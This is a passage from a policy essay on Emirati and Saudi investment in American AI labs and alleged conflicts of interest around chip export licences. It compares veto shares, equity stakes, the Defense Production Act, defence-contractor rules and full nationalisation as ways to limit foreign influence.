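| 8 May 2025 | Treasury announces a fast track for trusted foreign investors |
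| 13–15 May 2025 | Commerce drops the diffusion rule; the two governments announce their AI partnership |
| October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder |
| November 2025 | Commerce licenses 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and Humain |
| July 2026 | Commerce lets G42 and other approved buyers in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence |

The dates are not in dispute, and World Liberty's spokesman acknowledged the sale but said neither Trump nor Witkoff had any involvement in it, according to The Pulse of NH's *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*. In February 2026 Trump told reporters "I don't know about it" and said his sons were handling the business, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026) reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also quotes the defence that his assets are in a trust his children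 manage. In November he said again that he knew "nothing" about World Liberty and that every president has conflicts of interest. Late that month the company and the White House still denied any conflict, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

The claim that the money changed American policy is an inference from timing. Senate Banking Democrats list ten actions that benefited the UAE, but even they write only that these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Some entries are weak. One is G42's own announcement about its part in a State Department programme. Dropping the diffusion rule also helped many countries with no stake in World Liberty. The administration promised faster investment reviews in February 2025, well before MGX's stablecoin deal but after the sale of the 49% stake.

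Saudi Arabia's treatment partly tests the suspicion that Emirati investment in World Liberty influenced US chip policy. No Saudi investor is known to have bought into World Liberty, yet in November 2025 Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number of chips as the UAE's G42. That suggests officials were following a general Gulf policy, although the Trump family's company has also licensed its name to buildings in Saudi Arabia. The July 2026 rule fits the suspicion better, because it exempted Emirati buyers from licences but still required them for Saudi buyers. However, the UAE had also just supported the United States in a war, which could explain the difference.

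Records of who made the decisions would be better evidence than dates. On 11 February House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general whether the licences originated in the White House, whether career staff had objected, and whether the State, Defense and Energy departments had seen the applications in time. The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal* reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, demanded documents from World Liberty. Senate Democrats asked for hearings. *Democrats Call for World Liberty Probe, Seek Delay in Bank Charter Approval* (Terrett, 2026) reported on 4 December that four more House Democrats wanted regulators to investigate the company after USD1 briefly lost its dollar peg, and to delay its bank charter. All these requests came from the minority party, which cannot issue subpoenas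 alone. A committee chairman in the Congress that sits from January 2027 could compel answers.

This test of the fifth step does not require proof of a bribe. Critics of the labs say that an investor who could apply pressure is dangerous enough, even without proof that MGX has changed a lab's decision. By that standard, the president is more exposed than Dario Amodei. Anyone who excuses the president because nobody has proved an exchange of favours should excuse the labs for the same reason.

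### What each form of control would do

Most forms of state control would leave the Gulf funds' shares where they are.

| Form | Existing foreign shareholders | New data centres abroad | Money for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto share | Stay | Officials can block them if the terms say so | None |
| Passive equity stake | Stay | No new power | Only if the state buys new shares |
| Defense Production Act | Stay | Officials can put American orders first | Payment for those orders |
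| Defence contractor | Stay, with FOCI safeguards | Officials can set conditions | Contract revenue |
| Full purchase | Leave, with compensation | Officials decide | The state must supply it |

The best-known American veto share is in a company that foreigners own outright. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government received a golden share as a condition of approving the purchase. US Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shift production abroad or cut the investment that Nippon promised. While Trump is in office, he or someone he names exercises these rights. A similar share in OpenAI could let the government block the company from copying model weights to Abu Dhabi or selling stock to a foreign state. It would be a strong tool for an official who wanted to use it, but a lab that lost a Gulf investor to a veto would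 still need the money.

The US government's stake in Intel gives it less power than full control would. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded. The government has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel also took foreign money that month, when the Japanese company SoftBank bought $2 billion of its shares.

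In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) writes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Kalash warns that a government may become less willing to investigate or regulate a company it partly owns. The same conflict of interest would extend to foreign capital, since the Treasury would profit whenever Gulf demand pushed up OpenAI's share price. Kalash would put the stake in a separate fund with few or no voting rights. That would keep politicians from meddling in what the models are allowed to output, but it would leave the government no way to use its shares against a foreign investor.

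Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. A lab short of computing power might then have to serve the Pentagon before Abu Dhabi. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. The Act also contains the president's power to block foreign purchases of American companies, on which CFIUS relies, so invoking it would give officials little new power over foreign shareholders.

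The Cairo Review expects Washington to treat the labs more like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and priority for the government in a crisis. This would limit foreign influence more than an Intel-style stake would, because companies that do classified work must follow rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It would not end sales to the Gulf. The US government tightly controls weapons technology, but American defence companies have sold arms there for decades, often with its encouragement. In May 2025 the State Department approved $1.4 billion of arms for the UAE over the objections of members of Congress, who cited evidence that the UAE was arming one side in Sudan's civil war.

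Only a full purchase would remove the shareholders. It would probably need an act of Congress, since in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without one. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay a fair price for private property it takes, and the Court held in 1931 that this applies to owners from friendly foreign countries. Anthropic would cost about $1.75 trillion at its first-day closing price, and Abu Dhabi would receive between $17.5 billion and $52.5 billion in cash for MGX's probable 1% to 3% stake.

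If the government bought Anthropic, MGX would lose its votes and any right to information, and could no longer threaten to skip the next funding round. But it could invest the proceeds in a rival American lab or a foreign one, such as Mistral, so buying only Anthropic could shift the dependence on Gulf money to another lab. To remove Gulf investors from frontier AI in America, the government would have to buy every lab with outside shareholders, or ban such investments and leave the labs private.

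### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic without owning it

Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude, including on classified systems, but not for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits, and Anthropic was then blacklisted in March.

When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Cairo Review. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic complied, but said that the government had given it no specifics and that the problem was limited. At about the same time, another part of the government, the National Security Agency, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

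Washington can therefore cut a lab's sales and take its best products off the market without owning a share. It has more trouble making an unwilling lab do something. Anthropic lost government business when it was blacklisted, but the blacklisting could not make its engineers build an autonomous weapon. Advocates who want the government to command the labs thus have a fair argument for state control. But keeping out Gulf money only requires the government to stop labs from accepting it.

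The administration was willing to damage Anthropic in a dispute over military policy, but none of its published reasons for doing so concerned foreign shareholders, and it is not known to have objected to the company's Emirati owner. Gulf funds kept investing in Anthropic during the dispute. Officials therefore probably chose to let the Gulf investments continue, and state ownership of the company would not change that choice.

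The Cairo Review lists four events that could bring a harder takeover closer: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major advance that regulators missed, military dependence on the labs, and a geopolitical shock. It does not list foreign shareholding. The closest it comes is "a major offshore compute loophole", which it gives, along with a Chinese breakthrough, as an example of a geopolitical shock. Such a loophole would be a reason to act on data centres in Abu Dhabi, but not on the shares MGX holds.

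### Public ownership on other grounds

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders made the best-known recent proposal for public ownership in *The Guardian* in August 2026. They want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. They argue that the labs may never make a profit from their products, because models lose their value within months, leading models perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give similar models away. But they consider the products useful and think the public would lose something worth keeping if the companies collapsed.

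Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research and product teams would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the computing would become a regulated utility, like a public water or electricity system. They hope that models would then reflect democratic values instead of shareholders' interests, carry no advertising, and train only on properly licensed data. They oppose large payouts for executives or investors and would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service.

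They object to private investors in general, and foreign capital plays no part in their argument. An American venture fund is as much of a problem to them as MGX. Their condition was also far from met in December, because Anthropic had just completed the largest stock-market listing on record.

Their plan would still affect foreign dependence. Shareholders in a bankrupt company usually receive little or nothing, so buying a failed lab would remove Gulf owners at far less cost than buying a successful one. The purchase would also prevent a Gulf fund from buying the lab cheaply, much as Mubadala bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt FTX. A standing promise to step in would be worth considering for that reason alone.

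Schneier and Sanders also want to reduce spending by replacing the labs' competing training runs with scientific cooperation and limiting the computing power used for training. A lab that needed less money and electricity would have less reason to seek either in Abu Dhabi. This is the most plausible way for public ownership to reduce foreign dependence, but it would not suit Aschenbrenner or others who want state control so that America can build faster than China.

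Other 2026 proposals also rest on grounds that have little to do with Gulf investors. Kalash thinks a public stake could give citizens a share of AI's profits. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, as the Cairo Review describes it, mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. Investing in AI's *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* discusses giving labs federal land, faster energy permits and security clearances in exchange for shares. It cites the UAE's sovereign funds, along with Norway's and Singapore's, as models for America. The exchange might bring projects back from the Gulf by supplying the sites and power that labs look for abroad, but the government can grant land and permits without taking shares.

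### Voters, courts and Congress

Advocates of a takeover can reply that a conflicted official is easier to stop than a conflicted chief executive. A chief executive who takes Gulf money is doing his job, and the public cannot vote him out. An official who sells a public decision for private gain commits a crime, and voters can remove him or his party, judges can rule against him, and Congress can investigate him and withhold funds. Presidents also leave office on a fixed date, while Anthropic's founders may keep their majority of the general vote for many years. Full public ownership would also end all investors' rights, along with the informal pressure that investment review cannot address. This is the best argument for the fifth step, and it does not depend on trusting the present administration.

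The courts have been slow to provide that check. The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause bars a president from accepting profits or advantages from foreign governments without Congress's consent. The watchdog group CREW brought two lawsuits under the clause during Trump's first term and won in the appeals courts in both, but the Supreme Court dismissed them as moot after Trump left office, without deciding what the clause forbids (CREW, *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses*, 2026). In October 2026 a shareholder in Circle, a rival stablecoin issuer, sued Trump and World Liberty over more than $2 billion in UAE-linked deals (Henderson, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*, 2026). World Liberty says it follows all American laws. If the new case takes as long as the earlier ones, Trump may again leave office before it ends.

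Voters and legislators also need to know about a conflict of interest before they can act on it. The public learned of the World Liberty sale from a newspaper a year after it happened, and by then the Commerce Department had licensed the first chips for G42. House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) argues that digital currencies let foreigners pay the president's family almost anonymously. A listed lab has to publish audited accounts and name its largest shareholders, so outsiders may know more about Anthropic's foreign ties than about the president's.

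Even an honest president with no conflict of interest would want a great deal from Abu Dhabi. OpenAI mainly wants money, a site and customers there. The United States wants an air base, arms sales, help against Iran and the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has promised to invest. If the state ran the lab, a president could offer Abu Dhabi a copy of the best model in return, and might sincerely believe the deal served the country.

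Congress could limit such bargains in the law that set up the lab by forbidding its managers to send weights abroad, build overseas data centres or accept foreign state money without a vote of both houses. That would make a state-run lab considerably safer from Gulf influence than OpenAI is now. But Congress could also impose those limits on labs that stay private, and the president would then have no state lab to use in such bargains.
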